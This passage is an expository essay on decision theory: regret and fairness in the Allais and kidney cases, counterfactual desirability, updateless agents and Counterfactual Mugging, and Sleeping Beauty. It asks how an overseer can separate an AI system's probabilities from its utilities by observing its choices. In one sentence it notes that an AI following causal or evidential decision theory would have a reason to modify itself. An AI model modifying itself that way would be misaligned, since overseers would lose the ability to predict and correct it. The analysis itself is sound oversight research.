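Huttegger and Rothfus also prove a partial converse. If an agent prefers fh to fg but doesn't prefer "if f, then h" to "if f, then g", there is a decision problem in which it prefers one plan to another but no longer does after learning new information. This doesn't always make the agent abandon its best plan, so it is a weaker failure than dynamic inconsistency.

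They argue that the conditionals in a plan should be indicative, about what to do if something is in fact the case, and not about what would be good if it were the case. For example, an applicant with low self-esteem is sure that a prestigious law firm won't offer her a job. If she learned that it had, she would conclude that the job wasn't so grand and turn it down. She may still think that if the firm were to offer her the job, it would be good to accept. Her plan for what to do if she gets an offer should follow the first judgement, because she will have received the offer when she acts on the plan.

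Dynamic consistency doesn't help the overseer separate probability from utility. Once the lamp is red, the robot's earlier probability of a red lamp no longer affects its choice, so the overseer who watches it carry out its plan learns only which road it prefers for each colour. The two descriptions in the earlier table, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.5 and 0.5, predict the same behaviour at every stage.

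Bradley's theory can separate the two descriptions because it also compares observations with one another. With stakes of 1 and 9, the robot is indifferent between taking the wrong road on green and taking the wrong road on red, but it prefers taking the right road on red to taking the right road on green. The description with stakes of 1.8 can't match both attitudes, because adding constants that make the two wrong choices equally good also makes the two right choices equally good. But the robot can't choose the lamp's colour, so its choices of policy never reveal this preference.

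## Value that depends on what would have happened

The formula for the value of a policy adds up its results on each observation separately, so it can't describe a robot that ranks a slow delivery lower when another road would have been faster. People often have similar preferences. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather the hospital tossed a coin than gave the kidney straight to Bob, even if Bob then won the toss, because Ann would at least have had a chance. But if utility depends only on who receives the kidney, the coin toss is worth an average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed both. The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem for expected utility theory in 1967.

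Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to cover such preferences. They keep his averaging rule and Bolker's axioms and change only what a basic possibility consists of. In *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, Stefánsson (2014) argues that the most common alternatives to Jeffrey's theory can't be extended in the same way.

### Possibilities as lists of worlds

In the extended theory, a basic possibility is a list of worlds. The first is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would obtain if a particular supposition were true. Bradley introduced this idea in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* to specify when conditionals are true.

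In the fork-in-the-road example, let the only supposition be that the robot takes the short road. The three relevant worlds are a one-hour delivery by the short road, a lost parcel on the short road, and a three-hour delivery by the long road. Any of the three could be the actual world, but only the first two could obtain under the supposition, so there are six pairs of an actual world and a world under the supposition. Under a principle called centring, if a supposition is actually true, the world that obtains under it is the actual world. This removes two of the pairs.

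| What actually happens | If short road, then one hour | If short road, then parcel lost |
|---|---|---|
| Short road, one hour | Possible | Excluded |
| Short road, parcel lost | Excluded | Possible |
| Long road, three hours | Possible | Possible |

A factual proposition, such as "the robot takes the long road", consists of one or more rows, and a conditional consists of one or more columns. Both are sets of possibilities, so "and", "or" and "not" work on them in the ordinary Boolean way.

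The bottom row contains two possibilities with the same facts, so the facts alone don't determine whether the conditional is true. This lets Bradley reconcile Boolean logic with Adams' thesis, which his earlier theory did not combine. In the earlier die example, if we suppose that the number is even, each odd result divides into three equally likely possibilities, in which an even result would have been a two, a four or a six. "If even, then six" is true whenever the die shows a six and in a third of the odd cases, so its probability is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as the thesis requires.

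Lewis assumed that the conditional has probability 0 once we learn that the die doesn't show a six. Here it has probability 1/5, because the number may be odd and might have been a six had it been even. Averaging gives 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3, and the contradiction disappears. But Adams' thesis fails once we learn that the die doesn't show a six, unless we also revise our opinion of what would have happened.

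In general, the thesis holds if what would happen under a supposition is probabilistically independent of whether the supposition is true. Bradley illustrates this with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. How it would land if tossed depends on which it has, but not on whether anyone tosses it.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility theory in 1953. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, an agent chooses between lotteries L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4. The prize depends on which of 100 equally likely tickets is drawn. The last two columns of the table give each lottery's value in pounds, first as its average payoff and then with a penalty for missing a guaranteed gain.

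| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Average payoff | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 | 2,409 | 2,389 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 | 825 | 825 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 | 816 | 816 |

In experiments, people tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function for money produces both preferences under the expected-utility rule. Tickets 35 to 100 don't affect either comparison because they pay the same under both lotteries in each pair. For the remaining tickets, preferring L2 to L1 requires 34u(£2,400) to be greater than u(£0) + 33u(£2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

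Bradley and Stefánsson explain the pattern by regret. Someone who takes L1 and wins nothing could have had £2,400 for certain, while someone who takes L3 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. In their model, these two possibilities share the same facts, that the agent took the riskier option and won nothing, but differ in whether the agent would have been guaranteed a win if it had chosen otherwise.

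Suppose the agent values money at face value, but finds winning nothing after missing a certain gain as bad as losing £2,000. L1 is then worth

0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 2,389,

which is less than L2. The penalty doesn't apply to L3, which stays ahead of L4. Any penalty above £900 gives the same pattern, and the agent maximises desirability by Jeffrey's ordinary averaging rule.

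The Allais pattern depends on the agent minding the loss of a guarantee. Suppose it instead regrets only what its own ticket would have paid under the other lottery. On ticket 1, L1 and L3 both pay nothing where the alternative would have paid £2,400, so the penalty would lower both lotteries equally. A penalty above £900 would put L1 below L2 and L3 below L4, while a smaller one would leave L1 above L2 and L3 above L4.

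The same method applies to the kidney example. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob receives the kidney. For someone who cares about fairness, this is better if Ann would have received it on tails than if Bob would have received it on tails too. Each outcome of the toss is therefore better than giving the kidney directly to either patient, and so the average value of the two outcomes is also higher.

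### When desirability reduces to expected utility

Bradley and Stefánsson call a desirability function an expected utility if it values every conjunction "if S₁, then Y₁, and … and if Sₙ, then Yₙ" by averaging the desirabilities of SᵢYᵢ, weighted by the probabilities of the suppositions Sᵢ. This is equivalent to the formula for conjunctions in Bradley's earlier theory. They prove that, given centring, a desirability function has this form exactly when two conditions hold for any fact that is incompatible with a supposition S:

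- Prospect actualism: what would have happened under S makes no difference to how desirable the fact is.
- Fact-counterfact independence: what would have happened under S is probabilistically independent of the fact.

These conditions are sufficient for the formula. If the conjunction is true, exactly one supposition Sᵢ is true, and centring implies that Yᵢ is true too. Prospect actualism implies that the remaining conditionals add nothing to the desirability of SᵢYᵢ, and independence implies that learning the whole conjunction doesn't change the probability of Sᵢ. The formula then follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule.

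The Allais agent violates prospect actualism. Independence can fail even for an agent that cares only about what actually happens. Suppose such an agent knows that a prize is in one of two boxes. If it opens one and finds it empty, it knows that it would have found the prize in the other. The agent will welcome the news that it would find the prize in the left box, because it then knows where the prize is.

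The economist Paul Samuelson defended expected utility by arguing that, since heads and tails can't both come up, what happens on one shouldn't "contaminate" the choice between results on the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument supports actualism but doesn't establish that an agent should value the results separately, which also requires an assumption about beliefs. They find the combined conditions so implausible that they doubt rationality requires maximising expected utility.

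The box example seems less damaging to Savage's theory than to the general formula, because it uses the agent's own acts as suppositions, whereas Savage would use states such as "the prize is in the left box". The Allais and kidney cases are harder for him to avoid, because their suppositions include the results of random draws, which are the kind of state his theory is meant to cover.

### Regret or weighted chances

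An overseer who sees an AI system choose L2 and then L3 can't tell from those choices alone whether it cares about missed certainties, because another kind of agent would make the same choices. Bradley and Stefánsson mention Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which explains the Allais pattern by adding a risk function to probability and utility. Buchak's agent values a lottery by starting with the utility of the worst prize and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The risk function sets that weight based on the chance of getting at least that much.

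Suppose this agent also values money at face value and gives each ticket a probability of 1/100. It assigns weights of 0.96 to a 99% chance, 0.31 to a 34% chance and 0.30 to a 33% chance. The lotteries are then worth

L1: 0.96 × 2,400 + 0.30 × 100 = 2,334

L2: 2,400

L3: 0.30 × 2,500 = 750

L4: 0.31 × 2,400 = 744.

The system chooses L2 and L3 without caring about what it could have had. From these choices alone, the overseer can't tell whether the system has an unusual attitude to an outcome or an unusual way of using probabilities.

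She can tell these two agents apart by changing which options are available. Suppose gamble A pays £5,000 with probability 0.5, and gamble B pays £2,600 with probability 0.9. The regretful agent values A at 2,500 and B at 2,340, so it chooses A. She then adds a certain £1,000 as a third option. If the agent minds missing any guaranteed win as much as it minded missing £2,400, its value for A falls to 1,500 and its value for B to 2,140, so it switches to B. The agent with weighted chances values each gamble on its own, so the extra option can't change its preference between A and B.

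The kidney case provides another test. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in Buchak's theory a lottery can't be worth more than its best prize, so a strict preference for tossing a coin between two equally good results counts against her explanation. The absence of that preference would show little, because a system could regret missed certainties without caring about fairness. These tests also don't rule out an agent that both feels regret and weights chances.

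### Why a larger algebra doesn't fix the probabilities

An overseer can't recover unique probabilities just by having the agent rank conditionals too, though Bradley's earlier theorem might suggest otherwise. In the extended theory, sets of lists of worlds form a Boolean algebra, so Bradley and Stefánsson can apply Bolker's theorem to it directly, provided that the algebra is complete and atomless. But Bolker's uniqueness theorem also applies, and the transformation it allows changes the probabilities and desirabilities of counterfactual propositions in the same way as those of facts.

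The next table gives two descriptions of the robot at the fork, related by a Bolker transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/4 and d = 1. As before, we can make the algebra atomless by dividing each possibility according to coin tosses the robot doesn't care about.

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road, one hour | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Short road, parcel lost | 0.1 | −8 | 0.3 | −2.67 |
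| Long road; short road would have taken one hour | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Long road; short road would have lost the parcel | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both descriptions give the same ranking of every combination of these possibilities, including the conditionals. But the probability of losing the parcel, given that the robot takes the short road, is 0.2 in the original description and 0.6 in the transformed one. An overseer who knew how the robot ranked every fact and counterfactual still couldn't tell which probability it believed.

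The difference appears when we apply Bradley's formula for a single conditional. In the original description, "if short road, then one hour" has desirability

(0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.8 = 1,

by the averaging rule. The short road has desirability 0 and probability 0.5, so Bradley's formula also gives (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. In the transformed description, averaging gives

(0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.6 = 1.33,

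but Bradley's formula gives (4 − 0) × 0.5 = 2. If the overseer requires the pair to satisfy his formula, she can reject the transformed description.

She can reject every nonzero value of c for the same reason. If the robot takes the short road, the probability of a one-hour delivery by that road is 0.8(1 + 2c). If it takes the long road, the probability that it would have made a one-hour delivery by the short road is 0.8. Bradley's formula requires these probabilities to be equal, so c must be zero. His theorem yields unique probabilities because its axioms force the formulas to hold. The earlier calculation with a fair coin also relied on the formula for conjunctions.

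The overseer can infer part of this linking assumption from the ranking. Both descriptions give the two long-road possibilities the same utility, so she can tell that the robot doesn't care what would have happened on the short road. But she can't tell whether it thinks that taking the long road is evidence about what would have happened on the short one, because the original description treats these as independent and the transformed one doesn't.

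For an agent with Allais preferences, the formulas can't select a pair. They imply prospect actualism, which would make the agent indifferent between winning nothing after missing a guarantee and winning nothing without having missed one. But the agent does prefer one to the other, and every pair that fits its ranking has to reproduce that preference. The overseer could still impose the formula for conjunctions on a narrower class of conditionals, such as those about a coin toss the agent doesn't care about. One suitable case would fix c, but she would have to assume that the formula held there.

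The formulas are more plausible for the indicative conditionals in Bradley's earlier theory. Someone who is certain that the robot took the long road learns nothing of value from "if it took the short road, it delivered in an hour", but may still find "if it had taken the short road, it would have delivered in an hour" unwelcome news. Stefánsson (2016) argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to that of factual propositions. If that is right, an overseer who assumes the linking formulas for counterfactuals is making a substantive claim about the particular agent.

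### Whether the theory can fail

One objection to distinguishing outcomes by what would have happened is that any behaviour could then count as rational. A theorist can always explain seemingly inconsistent preferences by adding some difference between the outcomes. Broome, who included regret and fairness in the descriptions of outcomes before Bradley and Stefánsson did, recognised this danger. He allows a distinction between outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

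Bradley and Stefánsson reply that they build the extra possibilities from the original facts and suppositions, rather than adding "regretful" or "fair" as new basic properties. The same general method covers both the Allais choices and the kidney case. The agent's preferences among all the resulting propositions must also satisfy Bolker's axioms. For example, if an agent prefers winning nothing when it hasn't passed up a guaranteed prize to winning nothing when it has, it must rank "winning nothing" between the two.

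This reply is convincing for a full ranking, but less convincing for a record of choices. Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In Savage's theory, strict preferences can't form such a cycle. In the extended theory, "A, when B was the alternative" and "A, when C was the alternative" are different propositions. The three choices therefore compare six propositions in separate pairs, and a transitive ranking can always fit them. To make the theory testable, an overseer has to limit which counterfactuals the system may care about. For example, the hypothesis that the system regrets only what its own ticket would have paid is testable, and it can't explain the Allais choices.

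### Ranking what the agent holds impossible

Adding counterfactuals might seem to revive the objection that Savage's agent must rank things it considers impossible, since many counterfactuals concern events the agent is certain didn't happen.

But Bradley and Stefánsson leave propositions with probability zero out of the ranking, as Bolker did, and they don't require every combination of facts and counterfacts to be possible. A supposition must be true in any world that would obtain under it, so they too exclude the refreshing swim without water.

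An agent can also be certain that a supposition is false and still have an opinion about what would have happened if it were true. Suppose the robot is certain that it took the long road. "The robot took the short road" then has probability zero, so the robot doesn't rank it. But "the robot took the long road, and would have lost the parcel on the short one" can have positive probability. When the robot ranks this proposition, it compares ways the world might actually be, including what would have happened on the road it didn't take.

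A stricter critic might also reject these counterfactual claims and treat "I should have used the short road" as only a lesson for later trips. This explains some everyday uses of counterfactuals, but not why an agent would give something up to avoid regret over a choice it will never face again. The defence is also hard for the overseer to use. To leave the right propositions out of the ranking, she must already know what the system considers impossible, which is one of the beliefs she is trying to recover.

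## Agents that choose a policy without updating on what they observe

Like regret and fairness, keeping to a policy chosen in advance can lead an agent to give weight to things that didn't happen. Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows the difference this makes. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

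Paying now brings only a loss. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov closes off the easy reasons for paying. The agent had no chance to commit itself beforehand, because it hadn't heard of the game, and it will never meet Omega again. Nor can it console itself that a counterpart in some parallel world collects the prize, because the coin lands the same way in almost all of them.

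An updateless agent pays. It picks the policy that is best by its prior beliefs and follows it whatever it then observes.

### Choosing as if before the observation

Wei Dai first described updateless choice in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). When an observation rules out a possibility, his agent never sets that possibility's probability to zero. It chooses the response to the observation that would have the best consequences across all the possibilities it cares about, ignoring any possibilities that its response can't affect.

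In ordinary problems, this agent behaves just like one that updates. In one of Wei Dai's examples, it draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it states a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also what an updating agent would say. An overseer who saw only such forecasts couldn't tell which kind of agent made them.

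The two kinds of agent can choose differently when someone reasons about how the agent would act in a different situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example without a supernatural predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she decides after looking, she shows a low card, because that reduces her loss to zero. But Bob can then infer a high card whenever she hides it, so she loses a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one-half and she always loses 25 cents.

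*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defends choosing whole policies by arguing that an agent that does so can always imitate one that responds to each observation separately, but not the reverse. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, the agent must also set aside what it has learned when it chooses a policy. An agent that first learns that the coin landed tails, and then picks the policy with the best expected result, will still refuse Omega.

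Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory values it by how good it would be to learn that the act was done. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either theory refuse when Omega asks but would have agreed beforehand. An AI system that follows either theory would therefore have a reason to modify itself, which is risky. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* adds that updateless agents resist simple forms of blackmail. But according to *Embedded Agency*, the updateless approach makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation the agent might face.

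### The axiom that the payer breaks

Learning "tails, and I pay" is worse news for the agent than learning "tails, and I refuse", because paying leaves it $100 poorer. Bradley's axiom Preference for Conditionals therefore requires the agent to prefer "if tails, I refuse" to "if tails, I pay". By his formula for single conditionals, "if tails, I pay" is worse by 0.5 × 100 = 50. The updateless agent prefers it anyway. The $10,000 doesn't enter the formula because the agent would receive it on heads, and the formula includes only what happens on tails.

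An agent that satisfies the axiom can still want to commit before the toss. Nesov imagines a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. "I sign the contract" is an ordinary proposition, true whether the coin lands heads or tails, and Jeffrey's averaging rule values it at 4,950, so the agent would welcome having signed. Without a contract, it would prefer to keep its money.

Seamus Bradley's review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* quotes a more familiar example of this kind of split from Richard Bradley. He would prefer that, if a bully confronted him, he would act bravely, which is a preference about a conditional. But he predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run, which is a conditional preference. The updateless agent acts on its preference about the conditional even when the condition has come true.

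We can restore the axiom by including what happens on heads in the description of the outcome. The agent then compares two propositions:

- Tails, I pay, and I would have received $10,000 on heads.
- Tails, I refuse, and I would have received nothing on heads.

Suppose the agent values a dollar it would have won on heads k times as much as a dollar it has. The first proposition is then worth −100 + 10,000k and the second 0, so the agent prefers the first whenever k is above 0.01. Its choice is now consistent with Preference for Conditionals, but this requires giving up prospect actualism, since the agent cares about winnings it knows it will never receive.

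Alternatively, we can include both results of the toss in each option. By Bradley's formula for conjunctions, "if tails, I pay, and if heads, I receive $10,000" is worth 4,950, and "if tails, I refuse, and if heads, I receive nothing" is worth 0. Neither option conflicts with his axioms, but the formula gives heads a probability of one-half even though the agent has seen tails. So we can explain why the $10,000 counts, and predict that the agent pays, either by assuming that it has not revised its probability of heads or by giving it a utility for what might have been.

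### What a payment reveals

Let w(H) and w(T) be the weights the agent gives to results on heads and tails. If its utility is linear in money, it pays when

10,000 × w(H) > 100 × w(T),

so the weight on heads must exceed one hundredth of the weight on tails. A single payment therefore reveals very little. The agent would pay even if it gave heads only 2% of the total weight.

The overseer can measure the ratio by varying the stakes. Suppose the agent is willing to pay up to $2,500 for the same prize. The weight on heads is then a quarter of the weight on tails. This is more than an ordinary agent's behaviour on tails could show, since an agent that updates would refuse whatever it had once thought of the coin. But several explanations fit:

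- The agent thinks the coin is biased and gives heads a probability of 0.2.
- It thinks the coin is fair, but cares a quarter as much about what happens on heads.
- It thinks the coin is fair and cares equally about both results, but believes that Omega predicts correctly only 62.5% of the time. A policy of paying then raises its chance of the prize on heads from 0.375 to 0.625, a difference of a quarter.

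She may be able to rule out the third explanation by convincing the agent of Omega's record. Ordinary bets on the coin won't distinguish the first two if the agent's weights stay fixed, because the agent values those bets with the same weights. This is the same reweighting that affects choices over policies, except that one weight now belongs to a branch the agent knows isn't actual.

Alternatively, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that the agent is doing something like cooperating with its past self. The weights would then be the earlier self's beliefs, and a limit of $2,500 might show the extent of the agent's loyalty to that self.

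A refusal to pay Omega is ambiguous too. In a reply to *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagines a second predictor that gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting this predictor instead of Omega, the expected value of a policy of paying is $4,950(1 − p), and that of a policy of refusing is $10,000p. An updateless agent therefore pays Omega only if p is below about 0.33. An overseer who sees the agent refuse may conclude that it updates on its observations, when it actually gave a high prior probability to the other predictor.

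Caring nothing about a branch that isn't actual isn't obviously irrational, but it looks costly in a symmetric version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This supports paying whatever the relative importance of heads and tails, so the overseer learns nothing about the two weights from a preference for always paying over always refusing.

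### Probability as a degree of caring

If nothing in the agent's behaviour separates belief from concern, we might conclude, as some people do from the Bolker transformation, that the weights were never beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai considers four things that the probability of a possible world might mean:

- Only one world is real, and the probability is a belief about which one it is. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and the agent starts with no information about how that came about.
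- All the worlds are real, and the probability is a belief about which one the agent is in. But before it observes anything, the agent has no reason to favour one world, and the weights can't all be equal.
- Worlds are real to different degrees, which the probabilities measure. But these degrees seem arbitrary as well.
- All the worlds are real, and the probability is how much the agent cares about each.

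The fourth set of weights may be just as arbitrary, but Wei Dai leans towards it because an agent may be entitled to arbitrary values. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet every prior seems to contain some information. For example, one common proposal gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. If the weights express concern, the agent doesn't have to justify the choice of language as knowledge.

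One reader objected that an agent could then care only about worlds where everything goes well. Wei Dai replied that people don't choose their concerns this way, just as they don't decide to give every outcome infinite utility. He asked whether someone convinced that all worlds are real would spend all her money on lottery tickets. If not, she already seems to care more about simple worlds than about worlds where her ticket wins.

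The reader also argued that he remembered trying wishful thinking when he was younger, and it hadn't worked. He took this memory as evidence about which world he was in, but a theory of concern doesn't readily explain why it should be evidence of anything. This seems the more serious problem, because we use probabilities to learn from experience as well as to choose.

Wei Dai's proposal also requires the agent to value what happens in each world independently of what happens in the others. He notes in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that a probability for each world and a utility within each world can then represent the agent's preferences. In an example from a comment on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, an agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate in two worlds looks as if it gives them equal probability, but one that cares about the product of the two amounts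 is harder to interpret.

The contrast is less sharp than the comment suggests, because equal probabilities and a logarithmic utility also fit the second agent if both amounts are always positive. Ranking pairs of amounts by their product is then the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. Lotteries can distinguish an agent that values the worlds separately from one that maximises the expected product. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of (4, 1) and (1, 4), where the two numbers are the bars in each world, and another gives equal chances of (4, 4) and (1, 1). Each world has the same chance of four bars in both lotteries, so an agent that values the worlds separately is indifferent. An agent that maximises the expected product values the first lottery at 4 and the second at 8.5. An overseer could use such a comparison to check whether it makes sense to look for separate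 weights.

### Caring about quantum branches

Hilary Greaves had already made a similar proposal about quantum mechanics in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2004). On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and the experimenter has a successor in each branch. Greaves argues that an experimenter who knows all this has nothing to be uncertain about. But the experimenter still has to decide how to trade off her successors' interests, and she can use the weights that physicists ordinarily treat as probabilities to measure how much she cares about each one.

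The proposal is attractive mainly because it gives these weights a role in a theory without chance. The experimenter can calculate expected utilities as before, since the calculation doesn't depend on what the weights mean. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to show that a rational agent in such a world must use these particular weights.

Critics doubt that rationality requires this. The philosopher David Albert imagines someone who also cares more about branches in which he is fatter, because they contain more of him. Another objection is that physicists accept quantum mechanics partly because the frequencies they observe match its probabilities. If the weights measure only concern, it's unclear why a match should support the theory. Greaves later argued that an agent can use the caring weights to learn from evidence, much as it would use ordinary probabilities.

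The comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* contain a similar dispute about people who are repeatedly copied. One participant insists that such a person would observe a definite long-run frequency, and that a good theory should predict it. Others reply that different copies would remember different frequencies, and that there is nothing more to predict. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why we should expect to be among the copies with ordinary memories.

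Even if Greaves is right about quantum branches, her argument gives only limited support for paying Omega. The experimenter's successors all exist, so caring about them is much like caring about other people, whereas in Nesov's case almost nobody receives the prize.

### Sleeping Beauty

An agent that does update can also pay Omega if it is unsure where it is. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, but only if the coin lands heads, and the copy can't tell that it is one. Let s be the agent's probability that it is the copy. If it wants the original to have the money, paying is worth

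10,000s − 100(1 − s),

which is positive if s is above 1/101 and equals 4,950 if s is one-half. The weight on heads is now a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several agents one is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes up the general question of whether causal decision theory can justify the policy that is best beforehand in this way.

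Sleeping Beauty is the standard puzzle about such beliefs. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they make her forget waking and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the two days apart. Halfers hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. Thirders say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

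Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the puzzle into a choice. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her highest acceptable price depends on her probability for tails, but also on whether she counts one purchase or two in that case. If q is the probability and m is the number of purchases she counts, she breaks even at a price of

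qm / (qm + 1 − q).

| Probability of tails on waking | Purchases counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | One | £0.50 |
| 1/2 | Two | £0.67 |
| 2/3 | One | £0.67 |
| 2/3 | Two | £0.80 |

A causal reasoner counts one purchase, because her choice on one day doesn't cause her choice on the other. An evidential reasoner counts two, because buying now is evidence that she buys on both days. A price of 67p therefore fits both an evidential halfer and a causal thirder. Armstrong concludes that we can't work out either Beauty's view of probability or her decision theory from her actions alone.

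His anthropic decision theory avoids self-locating probabilities altogether. It uses only the coin's probability of 1/2 and asks which policy Beauty would want all her awakenings to follow. He regards it as updateless decision theory applied to cases of this kind. The answer now depends on her attitude to her later selves, whom Armstrong treats as copies of her. If she adds up their gains, a policy of buying at price x is worth

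½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she pays up to 67p. If she averages their gains, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she pays up to 50p. The first Beauty behaves like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they have the same information and use the same probability for the coin.

Her price can also depend on people outside the experiment. Suppose Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including N bystanders. Her highest price is then (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N) pounds. This is 50p with no bystanders and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as N grows. An overseer who took the price as a measure of belief would think that Beauty became more confident of tails as N grew.

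The ambiguity remains even if Beauty is selfish. In Armstrong's version with separate people, the coin toss determines whether both Beauty and an otherwise identical Snow White exist, or only one of them. If Beauty values only her own body, she pays up to 67p. If she also values whichever psychologically identical person exists if the coin lands heads, she pays up to 50p. Armstrong takes results like these to show that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. We can't use the usual betting arguments for having definite probabilities to decide between halfers and thirders without assuming how much the copies value one another.

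This is a practical problem for software, because an overseer who restarts a system from the same saved state puts it in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty. The system's bets may then reflect how it values its other runs.

### Bets that don't define a probability

David Matolcsi reaches a similar conclusion in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). He is sympathetic to defining a probability as the odds at which an agent would bet either way, but argues that the definition fails once we ask what the agent is betting.

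When the bets are paid in money, Beauty's bets imply a probability of 1/3 for heads. But a bet on hyperinflation, for example, has the same problem as the wife's insurance in Tsakas's example, because a dollar is worth less if hyperinflation occurs.

Matolcsi therefore tries betting pieces of chocolate. Each time Beauty wakes, she can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or to receive one with chance p from a random number generator. The value of p at which she is indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads. If eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, her choice satisfies

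½ = ½p + ½ × 2p,

so p is 1/3. If the repetition adds nothing, what matters on tails is whether she gets at least one piece, which has chance 1 − (1 − p)². The equation becomes

½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²),

and p is about 0.382. Intermediate views give intermediate figures.

A better prize might be something far away that the agent values for its own sake, such as the appearance of a new happy planet. With this prize, Sleeping Beauty's bets imply a probability of 1/3 for heads, and the method also works for ordinary questions about rain or inflation. But it fails for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, because we would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday matters and otherwise asks which action leads to a better world.

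A commenter replies that how likely something is differs from which hypothetical bets would win, even if the numbers often agree. The objection seems right. As with the Bolker transformation, the ambiguity shows that the agent has no definite probability only if probability is nothing more than bets, as Matolcsi believes. An overseer who has only the bets still faces the practical difficulty. If a system in Beauty's position is indifferent at p = 0.35, the overseer can calculate that it values two forgotten pieces of chocolate at about 1.6 times one piece, but only if she already knows that it treats the coin as fair and chooses as Beauty would have chosen on Sunday.

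## Further evidence that can separate beliefs from utilities

An overseer who independently knows an agent's beliefs or its utilities can solve for the other, as in the example of Sleeping Beauty's chocolate. How much she needs to know depends on what the agent ranks. A full ranking of propositions leaves only the parameter c undetermined, while a ranking of policies or of Savage's acts leaves the relative weight of every state undetermined.

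### Asking which of two things is more likely

Joyce gives the agent two rankings instead of one. The preference ranking orders propositions by how much the agent would like to learn that they are true, and the confidence ranking orders them by how likely the agent thinks they are. By Villegas's theorem, exactly one probability function fits a confidence ranking that meets these conditions:

- It is complete and transitive, and it puts the certain proposition above the impossible one.
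- If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, the agent is at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when it is at least as confident in X ∨ Z as in Y ∨ Z.
- Any proposition the agent thinks possible has a narrower one that it thinks less likely but still possible.
- If the agent is no more confident in any finite disjunction of X₁, X₂, … than in Y, the same holds for the infinite disjunction.

A further condition, Coherence, connects the two rankings. If X is more probable than Y in every probability-utility pair that fits the agent's preferences, the agent must be more confident in X than in Y. According to *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, an agent that meets all these conditions and Bolker's axioms has a unique probability function, and its utility function is unique up to scale and zero point.

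In the example with two paths and two worlds, this removes the remaining freedom. "L-world, left path" has probability 0.25(1 + c), and "L-world, right path" has probability 0.25(1 − c). If the robot is equally confident in the two, c is zero. If the robot is more confident in the second, c is negative, and the overseer can measure c with a die whose result the robot doesn't care about. Suppose the robot finds "L-world, left path" exactly as likely as "L-world, right path, and the die shows one or two". Then 1 + c = (1 − c)/3, so c is −1/2.

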